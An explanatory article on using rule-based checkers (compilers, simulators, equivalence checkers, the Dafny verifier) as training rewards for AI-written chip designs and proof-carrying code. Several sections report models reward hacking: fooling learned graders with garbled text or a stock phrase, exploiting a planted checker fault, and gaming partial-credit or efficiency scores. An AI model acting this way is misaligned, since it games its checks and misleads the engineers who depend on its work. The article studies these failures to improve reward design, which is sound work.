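# Automatic rule-based checking as a training reward for AI-generated engineering designs and control code

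## How a fixed checker becomes a training reward

Engineers now ask language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write chip designs, control code for machines, programs with mathematical proofs attached, and designs for mechanical parts. Unlike an essay or a piece of advice, this work can be checked by a program that applies fixed rules. For example, a compiler rejects code that breaks the grammar of its language, and a simulator runs a circuit on given inputs and records the outputs. These programs, or checkers, contain no trained model, and engineers built most of them to catch human mistakes.

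Developers have since turned checkers into training tools. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on methods for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where the reward comes from a checker. It kept the existing set-up for learning from human preferences but replaced the reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like, with a deterministic function. This function gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularizing the approach through its R1 model, and describe RLVR as the basis of most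 open reasoning models today.

### The training loop

In each round, the model receives a prompt, such as a request for a circuit that counts from 0 to 9 and starts again. The checker has a specification, the formal statement of the required behaviour, which for the counter could be a list of clock ticks with the correct output at each. The model writes several attempts, commonly eight or sixteen, which differ because sampling involves chance. The checker scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The model is never shown a correct counter and learns only from the scores.

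The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect on each task. GRPO uses the average score of the group instead. For output *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, it computes an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the mean of the group's rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger update when the advantage is further from zero.

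Suppose eight circuits go to the checker and two pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so *μ* = 2/8 = 0.25 and *σ* = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing circuit gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Positive values push the model towards a circuit and negative values push it away, and the eight values sum to zero. A passing circuit gets a larger value when fewer circuits in its group pass. It would get about +2.65 if it were the only one of the eight to pass, but about +0.38 if seven passed. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises drift from an earlier version of it.

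The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* took them from a trained reward model, so developers who combine GRPO with a fixed checker are making two separate choices.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight circuits fail, every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all eight pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is silent with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. With groups of eight, about two thirds are silent at a 5% success rate, and more than nine in ten at 1%.

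Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for a small language model. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would produce no signal in a given round, and with groups of 64, 17% would still produce none. Larger groups cannot help on problems the model never solves, and a model trained on very little code in a chip-design language may initially be unable to solve most tasks in it.

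One remedy is to discard groups in which every answer earns the same reward and sample again, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. In a small simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, this required 3.5 times as many samples. Engineering rewards can also give credit for partial success. *ChipSeek* (2025), which trains models to write the circuit language Verilog, gives separate rewards for using the required answer format, writing code that compiles, writing code that design software can turn into physical gates, and passing every test. A final reward scores power, delay and area relative to a reference design. The training program computes each later reward only if the check just before it succeeded. Proof tools also allow partial credit because they split a proof into many separate statements.

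Under GRPO, when no circuit in a group works, reducing the partial credit for code that compiles does not weaken its effect on training. If three of eight circuits compile and receive 0.2 each, while the other five receive nothing, the three get advantages of about +1.29 and the five get −0.77. Reducing the credit to 0.01 leaves these advantages the same, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Code that merely compiles is therefore reinforced as strongly as working code would have been, which is harmless only if compiling is a step towards working.

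A denser reward is not always a better one. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four code models with five different rewards. Rewarding valid syntax alone cut one model, DiffuCoder, from 65.2% to 49.4% on a standard set of programming problems. Its score was even lower, 47.6%, when a format reward was added to a test-based reward, but it reached 64.6% when four rewards were introduced one at a time, each after the model had mastered the previous one. The other model in that comparison performed well with combined rewards. All four models were small and the problems were short Python exercises, so the results may not carry over to hardware or controllers.

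### What a pass establishes

Checkers differ greatly in how much a pass tells an engineer, and the stronger ones generally need more preparation.

**Parsing and compiling** check that the text follows the rules of its language, but a circuit that compiles may still compute the wrong result. These checks need no task-specific preparation because the compiler already exists. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025), another Verilog training project, measured an average of 0.096 seconds to parse a sample into its grammatical structure.

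**Tests** check whether a design or program behaves correctly on chosen inputs. For circuits, a program called a testbench feeds in the inputs and compares the results with expected outputs, so the inputs and expected outputs must exist beforehand. Running tests can be very fast. Simulation in *QiMeng-SALV* took 0.039 seconds per sample, or under a millisecond when 60 processor cores shared the work. At that speed, the 60 cores could check the roughly 5.3 million outputs scored in DeepSeek's best-known training run in about an hour. Tests of ordinary software can be slower, and running them roughly doubled the training time of two of the four models that Ouyang and colleagues studied.

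Good tests are harder to obtain than fast ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its model, describes collecting 7,655 competition problems whose official test cases were not public. The team had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, then used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests and known wrong solutions to select tests that exposed errors. A trained model thus helped write the tests, though it was not used to grade solutions during training. Small test suites let many wrong solutions pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests in one popular benchmark 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 19 to 29%.

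**Equivalence checking** proves that a candidate circuit produces the same outputs as a reference design for every input, not just a chosen set. The reference is an implementation that engineers take as correct. *VeriInteresting* (2026) contrasts two Verilog benchmarks. VerilogEval simulates 156 tasks on a fixed set of test inputs, while VeriThoughts uses the open-source tool Yosys to prove equivalence with a reference. Equivalence checking requires an existing solution to the task, and a candidate must reproduce any mistakes in that solution to pass. The proofs are quick on very small problems but can take far longer on large circuits. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) reports about 0.4 seconds to compare two short statements about a circuit's timing.

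**Model checking** tests a property against a finite model of the system, so it needs no reference design. An engineer supplies the model and the property, for instance that two crossing traffic lights are never green together. The model checker then searches every state the system can reach for a violation. A pass establishes that the property holds in the model, but doesn't cover properties that nobody wrote down or behaviour of the real equipment that the model omits. The time depends on the number of states, so a check may finish at once or not at all. Thirty on-off variables already allow more than a billion combinations.

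**Deductive proof** uses a program verifier such as Dafny to try to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, even if the number of inputs is unlimited. Somebody has to write the specification in logic, stating what the program may assume and what it must deliver. Proofs usually need intermediate facts too, which the language model can write. The verifier breaks the task into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. Solving time is hard to predict, so developers set a limit, and a correct program fails if the solver runs out of time. The model may also weaken the specification or assume what it is supposed to prove, a risk specific to this set-up. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore adds an audit that rejects such candidates even if the verifier accepts them.

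### Fixed rules or a learned grader

The alternative to a rule-based checker is a learned grader, a model trained to score outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* gave reasons against learned graders that later projects adopted. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. It avoided learned graders because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model raised its measured reward without doing the intended task. Retraining the graders would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process. With the rule-based rewards, accuracy on a demanding school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

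DeepSeek still used learned graders to reward helpfulness and harmlessness, for which no rule exists, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of one training stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. In the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge that slow evaluation had kept them from applying reinforcement learning widely to software engineering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the advantages of a fixed rule: it returns the same score each time, takes almost no compute, and spares developers from running a second model.

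*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on DeepSeek's reasoning by comparing rule-based checkers with language-model graders on mathematics. When the rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, mostly because of unfamiliar notation. Having a small language model review the rejections raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. The team then trained a grader that was better at spotting correct answers, but the model under training learned to fool it. Empty characters or garbled text were enough to mislead many such graders. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader tended to approve.

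The worry about reward hacking was justified, but fixed rules can be hacked too. Their repeatability has a drawback, because a model can learn to exploit an error that occurs every time. When researchers planted a fault that made a checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Random errors, by contrast, largely cancel out over many samples. In one experiment in the survey, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards.

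Some developers try to combine the advantages of both approaches by giving a language model a written list of criteria, or rubric. The criteria are fixed, but a learned grader still decides whether an output meets them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the grader's biases, such as favoring long answers, directly affect the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with the weak grader GPT-4o-mini raised the reward steeply, while scores from a panel of stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, the reward and the panel's scores rose together, so a better grader helps a great deal.

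### Intent, specification and artefact

An artefact's intent is what the people who commissioned it need it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is an attempt to state that intent formally. A checker compares the artefact only with the specification, so errors can enter when the specification is written or when the artefact is checked against it.

The comparison itself may go wrong. A checker that matches text will reject "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2", which is a false rejection. Accepting a wrong artefact is a false acceptance. A checker's settings alone can greatly change how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of correct, differently written answers.

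The specification may also misstate the intent, and then even a flawless checker will pass the wrong thing. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, has a small core program that verifies every step of a proof, but it certifies only the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind. An audit of five benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi discuss produced 4,833 findings, including statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove. A specification is weak if some wrong artefacts also satisfy it, and computer scientists have proposed several formal definitions of a complete one.

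A circuit in *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on an AI research agent, shows how easily the gap arises. The circuit multiplies and adds numbers, and its outputs matched a reference program bit for bit on random and extreme inputs, first as a design description and again after layout as physical gates. These tests were simulations on chosen inputs, though the report calls them equivalence checks. The design relies on its weights arriving over exactly eight clock cycles, and the testbench always loads them that way. The testbench cannot settle whether the circuit is correct, because that depends on how the rest of the chip is meant to load it. As a training reward, the same checks would have scored this circuit no lower than one that works with any loading pattern.

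## Chip designs scored by simulators and equivalence checkers

Engineers describe digital circuits in Verilog, a text language that resembles ordinary programming code. A program runs its instructions one after another, but the parts of a circuit all work at the same time, so Verilog describes what the parts do and how they connect. The counter from the training example, which counts from 0 to 9 and starts again, takes six lines:

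```verilog
module counter(input clk, input rst, output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)         q <= 0;
    else if (q == 9) q <= 0;
    else             q <= q + 1;
endmodule
```

A module is a named circuit with outside connections called ports. This one has a clock input, a reset input and a four-bit output, `q`. Each time the clock signal rises, the circuit sets `q` to 0 if reset is on or `q` has reached 9, and otherwise adds one to `q`. Engineers call this style register-transfer level (RTL) because it specifies what each register, a small memory inside the circuit, will hold after the next clock tick.

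Verilog suits RLVR because it is text that language models can write and free tools can check. Icarus Verilog compiles and simulates a design. Yosys turns it into logic gates and can compare it with another design, and OpenROAD helps estimate its power, delay and area. Reference designs are also easy to collect. *QiMeng-SALV* started with 165,000 modules that an earlier project had gathered from GitHub, and kept the 135,000 that were valid Verilog. But public modules rarely come with a testbench or a clear description of the task, and companies keep most of their designs private (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*). Training projects therefore have language models write the missing parts, and some of the models' mistakes end up in the reward.

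### Two staged rewards for one counter

*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) checks each attempt at writing Verilog code in three steps. Icarus Verilog first compiles the code, and a failure gets a reward of zero. The training program then compares the module's name and ports with those in the task. A partial match earns an intermediate reward, and a full match earns more. Finally, eqy, an equivalence checker from the Yosys project, compares the circuit with a reference design. Equivalent circuits earn the maximum reward, and near-misses earn slightly less. The paper ranks the nonzero rewards but doesn't give their amounts.

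In *ChipSeek*, compiling, passing every test and synthesis (the conversion into physical gates) earn 1 each. The power, delay and area scores that follow are the reference design's value divided by the new design's value, so a circuit with 80 units of area against the reference's 100 scores 1.25. Different attempts at the counter would earn the following:

| Attempt | Shi and Gao | *ChipSeek* |
|---|---|---|
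| Missing semicolon | 0 | Syntax 0, all later rewards 0 |
| Compiles, but names its output `count` | Intermediate reward for a partial interface match | Syntax 1, function 0 if the testbench looks for `q` |
| Right ports, but counts to 10 | More than the intermediate reward, less than the maximum | Syntax 1, function 0 |
| Correct and identical to the reference | Maximum | Syntax 1, function 1, synthesis 1; power, delay and area 1 each |
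| Correct, with a fifth less area | Maximum | As above, but area 1.25 |

Adding the rewards for compiling and passing tests together before applying GRPO could reinforce code that merely compiles as strongly as code that works. *ChipSeek* instead calculates a separate advantage for each reward, then adds the advantages with different weights. The weight for compiling follows the share of attempts that fail to compile, smoothed over time, so if seven in eight attempts compile, it drifts towards one eighth. The weight for passing the tests stays fixed.

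The early stages seem to matter more for speed than for learning. When *ChipSeek* removed the syntax reward, the share of first attempts that worked fell only from 71.4% to 70.9%. Removing the reward for passing the tests lowered that share by 14.3 percentage points. Stopping at the first failed stage and running many checks in parallel cut the time spent computing rewards by 93.5%.

Efficiency scores can reward a design that ignores part of its specification, as one of the project's showcase designs illustrates. The task description asked for a circuit that shifts the bits of a number, built from small switching modules named `mux2X1`. The trained model left out these modules and described the shift directly, which let the synthesis tool find a layout with 13.3% less area. *ChipSeek* presents this as a success, and for many purposes it would be. But simulation compares only outputs, so it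 cannot detect whether a circuit has the requested structure. An engineer who needed those modules, perhaps because other parts of the chip relied on them, would have received the wrong design with an above-average reward.

### Where the expected outputs come from

*VeriReason* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generates at least 100 test vectors, or sets of input values, for each task. Some target stated requirements and boundary cases, while others are random. It runs the reference design on them once, saves the outputs and compares every attempt's outputs with them. An attempt whose outputs all match earns 2.0. Code that is valid but wrong earns 0.1 plus up to 1.0 for structural similarity to the reference, and invalid code earns nothing.

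Under this formula, the counter that counts to 10 would earn close to 1.1, because it differs from the reference in only one number. A counter with an equally small mistake but a different structure would earn less. Shi and Gao object that a model can raise such similarity scores without making its circuits work better.

*QiMeng-SALV* feeds random inputs to the attempt and the reference and compares each output signal separately. Suppose the counter also had a `carry` output that switches on when the count returns to 0. If an attempt got `q` right and `carry` wrong, a whole-module test would fail it, but *QiMeng-SALV* traces which lines of code produce `q` and trains only on those. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

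Partly correct attempts improved training only when their correct parts were separated out. On RTLLM v1.1, a set of 29 design tasks, a model trained only on fully correct attempts solved 57.4% on the first try. Adding partly correct attempts in full lowered this to 55.3%, presumably because the model also learned their mistakes. Restricting training to the lines of code that produced correct signals raised it to 62.6%.

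Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, have the language model GPT-4o write a complete testbench, including the expected results, and improve it until it exercises enough lines of the reference design. The team then runs the reference design under the testbench, and GPT-4o corrects the testbench wherever the design's output differs from the expected result. The team discards the task if any mismatch remains after three rounds. This process produced usable testbenches for 6,704 of 8,291 designs.

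The correction step removes many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it relies on the reference being right. Suppose the reference is a decimal counter from GitHub that counts to 10 by mistake. GPT-4o correctly sets the expected value after 9 to 0, based on the description, then changes it to 10 to match the reference's output. A correct counter now fails, and one with the same mistake passes. Saved outputs or a signal-by-signal comparison would have the same problem, since all three methods measure agreement with the reference.

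Even professional reference designs can contradict their documentation. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) confirmed several contradictions between the documentation and the Verilog code of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. In a block that generates timed pulses, the documentation describes a register that delays the output by one clock cycle, but the code sends the output straight through. In the random-number generator, a signal confirming a request should, according to the documentation, rise after all the requested data has been consumed, but the code raises it as soon as the data exists. Code that a model wrote from the documentation would fail an equivalence check against either block.

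Benchmarks have similar faults. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) audited three sets of Verilog problems and found 26 problems with defects that affect the verdict. The paper's method generates each circuit with a proof that it satisfies a formal contract for the task. For each contradictory problem, the method produced five different circuits, all with such proofs, but none passed the benchmark's testbench.

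Zhu and colleagues try to remove mismatches before training. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, describes a GitHub module in words, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a new module from the description alone. They keep the task only if the two modules behave alike in simulation. This should catch a description that omits an important detail, such as whether reset takes effect immediately or at the next clock tick, but it does not catch a mistake in the original module, because DeepSeek-V3 can describe the mistake accurately and DeepSeek-R1 can reproduce it. When the team skipped the comparison and used DeepSeek-R1's modules as references, rewards stayed notably lower throughout training.

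### A state that random tests never reach

Zhu and colleagues base their reward on a simulation that is more thorough than most, though they call it equivalence checking. They first use Yosys to identify the clock and reset signals in the reference design. A typical circuit with memory then goes through 100 runs that each begin with a proper reset, and another 100 in which reset switches on and off at random. Each run lasts 500 clock cycles and compares the outputs every time the clock signal changes, which makes 200,000 comparisons. The reward is 1 if every comparison matches and the answer has the required format, and 0 otherwise.

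A larger counter that should go from 0 to 999 and start again needs a ten-bit register, which can hold numbers up to 1,023. If an attempt leaves out the line that returns the counter to 0 after 999, the counter would continue to 1,023 before overflowing to 0. Each run begins near 0 and lasts 500 cycles, so neither circuit gets much past 500. All 200,000 comparisons match, so the faulty counter earns the full reward, and more runs of the same length would not expose the error.

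An equivalence checker can find the fault without running the counter up to it. It treats the register's contents as an unknown number, the same in both circuits, and uses a solver to look for a value that makes the circuits behave differently at the next clock tick. The solver returns 999, because the reference then goes to 0 while the attempt goes to 1,000.

Under a reward like that of *ChipSeek*, the faulty counter could even score higher than a correct one if the testbench is short, because it doesn't need the gates that detect 999 and so would probably take up less area. Any logic that the tests never exercise lowers the model's reward by adding area, without helping the design pass.

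Longer runs would expose this fault, but other rare cases depend on the inputs. For example, an electronic lock might open for only one 32-bit code. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so a test with 100,000 random inputs would cover roughly one in 43,000 of them. A circuit that never opens the lock would therefore pass more than 99.99% of the time. An equivalence checker would produce the missing code as a counterexample.

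Equivalence checks can also reject good designs, and stricter matching can make this more common. The four-bit register in the decimal counter can hold 10 to 15, although the counter never reaches these values after a reset. A design that tests for "9 or more" sends these values back to 0, while the reference tests for exactly 9 and keeps counting. A checker that starts from any register value may report this difference even though it could never matter in use, but one that starts from reset will not.

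### How many errors the tests let through

To measure how often their simulation misses faults, Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into reference circuits with memory and then ran the tests. Their simulation caught 65% of the errors, while testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%. In a separate check, the DeepSeek-V3 testbenches rejected the reference design itself in 7.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the simulation. Some of the inserted changes may not have affected behaviour, leaving nothing to catch. Even so, a reward based on tests that miss anything near a third of subtle errors will often reinforce wrong circuits.

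Other projects have applied the same method, known as mutation testing, to benchmarks. *GateTruth* (2026) inserted standard faults into designs from RTLLM v2.0, a 50-task successor to RTLLM v1.1, and ran the benchmark's own testbenches on them. The median testbench caught 74.0% of the faults, and 72% of the testbenches fell below the minimum set by the audit. The designs share authors and a coding style, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. *GateTruth* also did not measure how often the testbenches reject correct alternative designs, because that would have required independent correct designs or formal specifications, which the benchmark doesn't have.

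Some testbenches check almost nothing. *NotSoTiny* (2025) studied designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme in which many small circuits share one manufactured chip. When language models rewrote parts of these designs, 95–97% of the code that compiled also passed the original testbenches. Only about 26% of the testbenches contained more than one check and exercised at least 80% of the design. A reward based on the other testbenches would have measured little more than whether the code's syntax was valid.

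Multi-step methods can produce better testbenches. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes CorrectBench, which tries each new testbench on imperfect circuits and has a language model repair any that cannot distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect. Another survey, *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), reports that 70.13% of CorrectBench's testbenches pass evaluation, compared with 72.22% for a later method that combines several testbenches. But Zhu and colleagues consider these methods too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning.

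None of these figures gives the share of passing designs that are wrong, which *AutoVeriFix* (2025) defines as a testbench's false positive rate. That share also depends on how many wrong designs the model writes.

### What the training achieved

Several projects started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in its version with seven billion parameters. They first trained it on worked examples (supervised training) and then applied reinforcement learning or DPO. The table shows how many of the 156 tasks in VerilogEval-Human, a benchmark with descriptions written by people, each model solved at the first attempt:

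| Project | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning or DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 31.9% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| *ChipSeek* | 27.8% | 34.7% | 62.2% |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | 23.9% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | 33.6% | 46.7% | 49.7% |

The projects' scores for the original model can differ widely, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. On the other part of the benchmark, where a language model wrote the descriptions, Shi and Gao list a success rate of 8.8% for DeepSeek-Coder, while *ChipSeek* lists 52.2%. Differences in prompting or in how the projects extracted the code may explain the gap.

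*ChipSeek* gained the most from reinforcement learning, 27.5 points, but its supervised training had achieved little. Zhu and colleagues had already beaten *ChipSeek*'s final score by training a model on 87,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A model may therefore be able to learn some of what reinforcement learning adds by copying a stronger model instead.

Copying another model's solutions doesn't explain all of the improvement. On RTLLM v1.1, reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt success rate of Zhu and colleagues' model from 57.4% to 72.9%, while DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that supplied the solutions, scored 64.8%. The whole training took about 2,656 GPU-hours on A100 processors. Reinforcement learning also made the circuits in *ChipSeek* more efficient. *ChipSeek*'s main measure is the product of energy, delay and area relative to the benchmark's own designs, and lower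 is better. Supervised training worsened it from 1.04 to 1.31, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.88.

Shi and Gao, whose reward included true equivalence checking, report 49.6% on VerilogEval-Human with a DeepSeek-Coder model. On RTLLM v1.1, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 68.9% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model that used reinforcement learning. They attribute the gain to updating the model only at the 20% of code positions where it was least certain. Without this restriction, the RTLLM figure was 62.0%, a difference of only two of the 29 tasks. They did not train the same model with simulation in place of equivalence checking, so their results do not show how much the stronger checker helped.

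Wang, Yao and colleagues tried a finer-grained reward, the share of tests passed, and trained their model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO. First-attempt success on a newer version of VerilogEval fell from 47.8% to 45.4%. They suspect reward hacking, but most of their results also got worse when they used PPO with three rewards based on similarity to the reference code, so the algorithm or its settings may have caused the drop.

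Teng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRL*, used a learned grader to supply the reward. They ran testbenches on many attempts, built 240,000 pairs of better and worse circuits, and trained a second model to predict which would do better. They argue that direct test results are too sparse because so many early attempts score zero. In one of their examples, a circuit's reset took effect immediately instead of at the next clock tick, so it passed only three of ten tests although it needed just a small correction. Their version of Qwen2.5-Coder reached 69.3% on VerilogEval-Human, about the same as Zhu and colleagues' version. On this evidence, scoring every attempt directly with a checker has no clear advantage in benchmark results, though the grader also depended on a checker because it was trained on testbench results.

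### Learning from problems that already have solutions

Equivalence checking needs an existing solution, so models train on solved problems. Zhu and colleagues narrowed the set further by keeping only tasks that DeepSeek-R1 had already solved, to ensure that each was solvable and free of errors. They also removed tasks that weaker models could solve, leaving about 3,100 of the original 150,000.

A model can still learn from solved problems and then attempt tasks that nobody has solved. *ChipSeek* tested its model on larger designs, including parts of processors, that averaged about 560 lines. The model produced at least one working design in five attempts for 53.3% of them, compared with 34.4% for OpenAI's o1. It was better at optimizing arithmetic circuits than control and memory circuits, possibly because its training data contained fewer of the latter.

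An equivalence checker needs a reference design to compare against. If an engineer asks for a circuit that has no earlier version, someone would have to build that reference first, which would make the model's work largely redundant. Equivalence checking is more useful when the engineer already has a working design and wants a smaller or faster one, because the old design defines exactly what the new one must do.

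*ChipMATE* (2026) tries to work without a finished reference. It trains two models together, one that writes Verilog and one that writes a Python simulation of the same circuit. Each works from the written description without seeing the other's output. A program compares the two results clock cycle by clock cycle, and the models revise their work until they agree or run out of turns. Disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both can make the same mistake. For example, if the description says only that the counter "resets to 0", both models may assume that reset waits for the next clock tick when the engineer needed it to act immediately. Engineers can instead write down properties that a new design must satisfy. This requires no reference, but they have to decide when the list is complete.

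## Programs scored by a proof verifier

Program verifiers can prove that software satisfies such a list of properties. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, researchers at UC Berkeley and Amazon Web Services trained language models using two verifiers: Dafny, which has its own programming language, and Nagini, which checks Python programs.

### What the verifier has to prove

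The following Dafny program, based on an example in the paper, searches an array (a numbered list) for a target value. It returns the position of the first match, or the array's length if there is none.

```dafny
method Find(numbers: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= numbers.Length                            // P1
  ensures pos < numbers.Length ==> numbers[pos] == target       // P2
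  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> numbers[k] != target     // P3
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < numbers.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= numbers.Length                        // I1
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> numbers[k] != target // I2
    decreases numbers.Length - pos
  {
    if numbers[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method finishes. P1 keeps the answer between 0 and the array's length. P2 requires the target to be at the returned position, unless that position is the array's length. P3 rules out any earlier match. Together they allow exactly one answer for each input. Without P3, a method that always returned the array's length would pass without reading any elements.

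A precondition, marked `requires`, states what must be true before the method starts. This search needs none because it works on any array. A faster search that repeatedly halves the range would need a sorted array, and the verifier would reject any call to it unless it could prove that the array was sorted.

Preconditions and postconditions are the core of the specification. The verifier also needs loop invariants because it cannot check every possible array length one by one. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Invariant I2 is that no element examined so far equals the target. It is true at the start because nothing has been examined, and it remains true because the loop continues only after a mismatch. If the loop runs out of elements, I1 implies that `pos` equals the array's length, and I2 then implies P3. The `decreases`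 line gives a termination measure, a quantity that falls with each pass and cannot fall forever, which here is the number of elements left.

Dafny turns a program and its annotations into proof obligations, including some that aren't written explicitly, such as that `numbers[pos]` never reads past the end of the array. A correct program still fails verification if its invariants are too weak, and in practice writing good invariants is the main difficulty.

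The team built two tasks from programs that already had proofs. In annotation repair, the model receives the specification and correct code, and writes the missing invariants and other proof hints. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, see which obligations failed, run the program, and submit and revise attempts. The reward depends on its best submission.

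### Credit for part of a proof

Earlier projects, including Tan's in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), rewarded the verifier's pass-or-fail verdict, which gives GRPO no signal when a whole group fails. The Berkeley and Amazon team instead used the list of failed obligations that comes with the verdict. Their reward sorts obligations into five categories, with different weights for the two tasks:

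| Category | What the verifier must prove | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | The method delivers what it promises | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preconditions | Each call meets the called method's requirements | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | No reading outside an array, no division by zero | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Invariants | Rules for loops and data types always hold | 0.25 | 1.00 |
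| Termination | Loops and recursive calls end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a task has *N* obligations in a category and the verifier reports *e* failures there. The share proved is *r* = (*N* − *e*)/*N*, or zero if there are more failures than obligations. The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that the task uses:

Ω = Σ *w* *r* / Σ *w*

Take a code-generation task with three postconditions, two invariants on its data types, and some safety and termination obligations, but no preconditions. An attempt fails one postcondition and one invariant and proves the rest. Its ratio is

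Ω = (1.00 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) / (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 0.77

With the annotation-repair weights, the same failures would give 0.67, because the failed invariant would cost more.

In one repair episode, the program had to decide whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Over four submissions, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.67 to 1.0, and then to 3.0 for a complete proof. The last missing step was to tell Dafny that the first *i* elements are the whole array when *i* equals its length. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three submissions nothing. In another episode on the same task, the model made 18 submissions without finding wording that Dafny could use, so a correct program failed.

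The team fixes the counts *N* before the model starts. They remove the code or proof hints from the task, run the verifier, and record which obligations remain open. Otherwise the model could raise its score by adding easy obligations. For example, if its own invariants counted, a model that had proved one of two obligations could add eight invariants that are just `true` and score nine out of ten without getting any closer to a complete proof.

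In code generation, a fixed count leaves out the loop invariants that the model writes, because the task comes without code and so has no loops. An invariant that fails therefore does not directly lower the score. But the verifier assumes a loop's invariants when it checks the code that follows, so false invariants can make the postconditions appear proved.

In one episode, the partial credit ranked a wrong method above a right one. The task was to find the first pair of numbers in an unsorted array with a given sum. The model's first attempt moved inward from both ends, which works only on sorted arrays. The verifier rejected its invariants but reported no failed postcondition, so the attempt got a ratio of 1.0. The third attempt correctly tried every pair in order but lacked the necessary invariants, and it got 0.67. Both attempts still scored well below a complete proof.

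Annotation repair also tests the intermediate steps of a proof, using probes that the model never sees. The team takes each invariant or other hint from the reference proof and inserts it into the model's attempt as an assertion, a statement that the verifier must prove at that point. For the array search, one probe would check whether the attempt's own invariants imply that the target has not appeared so far. An attempt would pass with any wording of I2 but fail with only I1.

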